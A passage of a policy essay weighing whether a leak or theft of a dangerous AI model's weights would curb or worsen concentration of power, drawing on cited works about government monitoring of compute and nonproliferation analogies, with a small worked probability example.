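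*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, the authorities would have to monitor the developer's computers to make sure nobody was running it, and watch for anyone taking the weights out. Deleting the model would not be enough, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody yet knows how to verify that they are all gone. By the same reasoning, if the weights leaked publicly, the authorities would have to monitor anyone with enough chips to run the model.

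The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns how much effort such controls can require. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even that was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can track. Large models need chips, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling, so controls on a leaked model would have to cover more and more people. A ban on open-weight models, which Alexander expects after a serious attack, would also remove the lawful alternative that most weakens a monopoly today.

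This can reverse the result of the first example. Suppose a theft has a 20% chance of bringing the developers under tight government control, and such control raises the chance of capture by one percentage point. The theft then adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the chance of capture, which cancels the leak's entire margin.

The objection has limits. A theft that nobody discovers provokes no reaction, although it also deters nobody. A government might respond by requiring better security without taking over the companies, and its emergency measures may not last. For example, the Commerce Department ended the June order after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Control may also tighten without any theft, in which case a leak adds less to it.

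Tighter control also cannot recover a copy that has already leaked, so the first leak would still limit how much power anyone could gain from that model, though not from its better-guarded successors.
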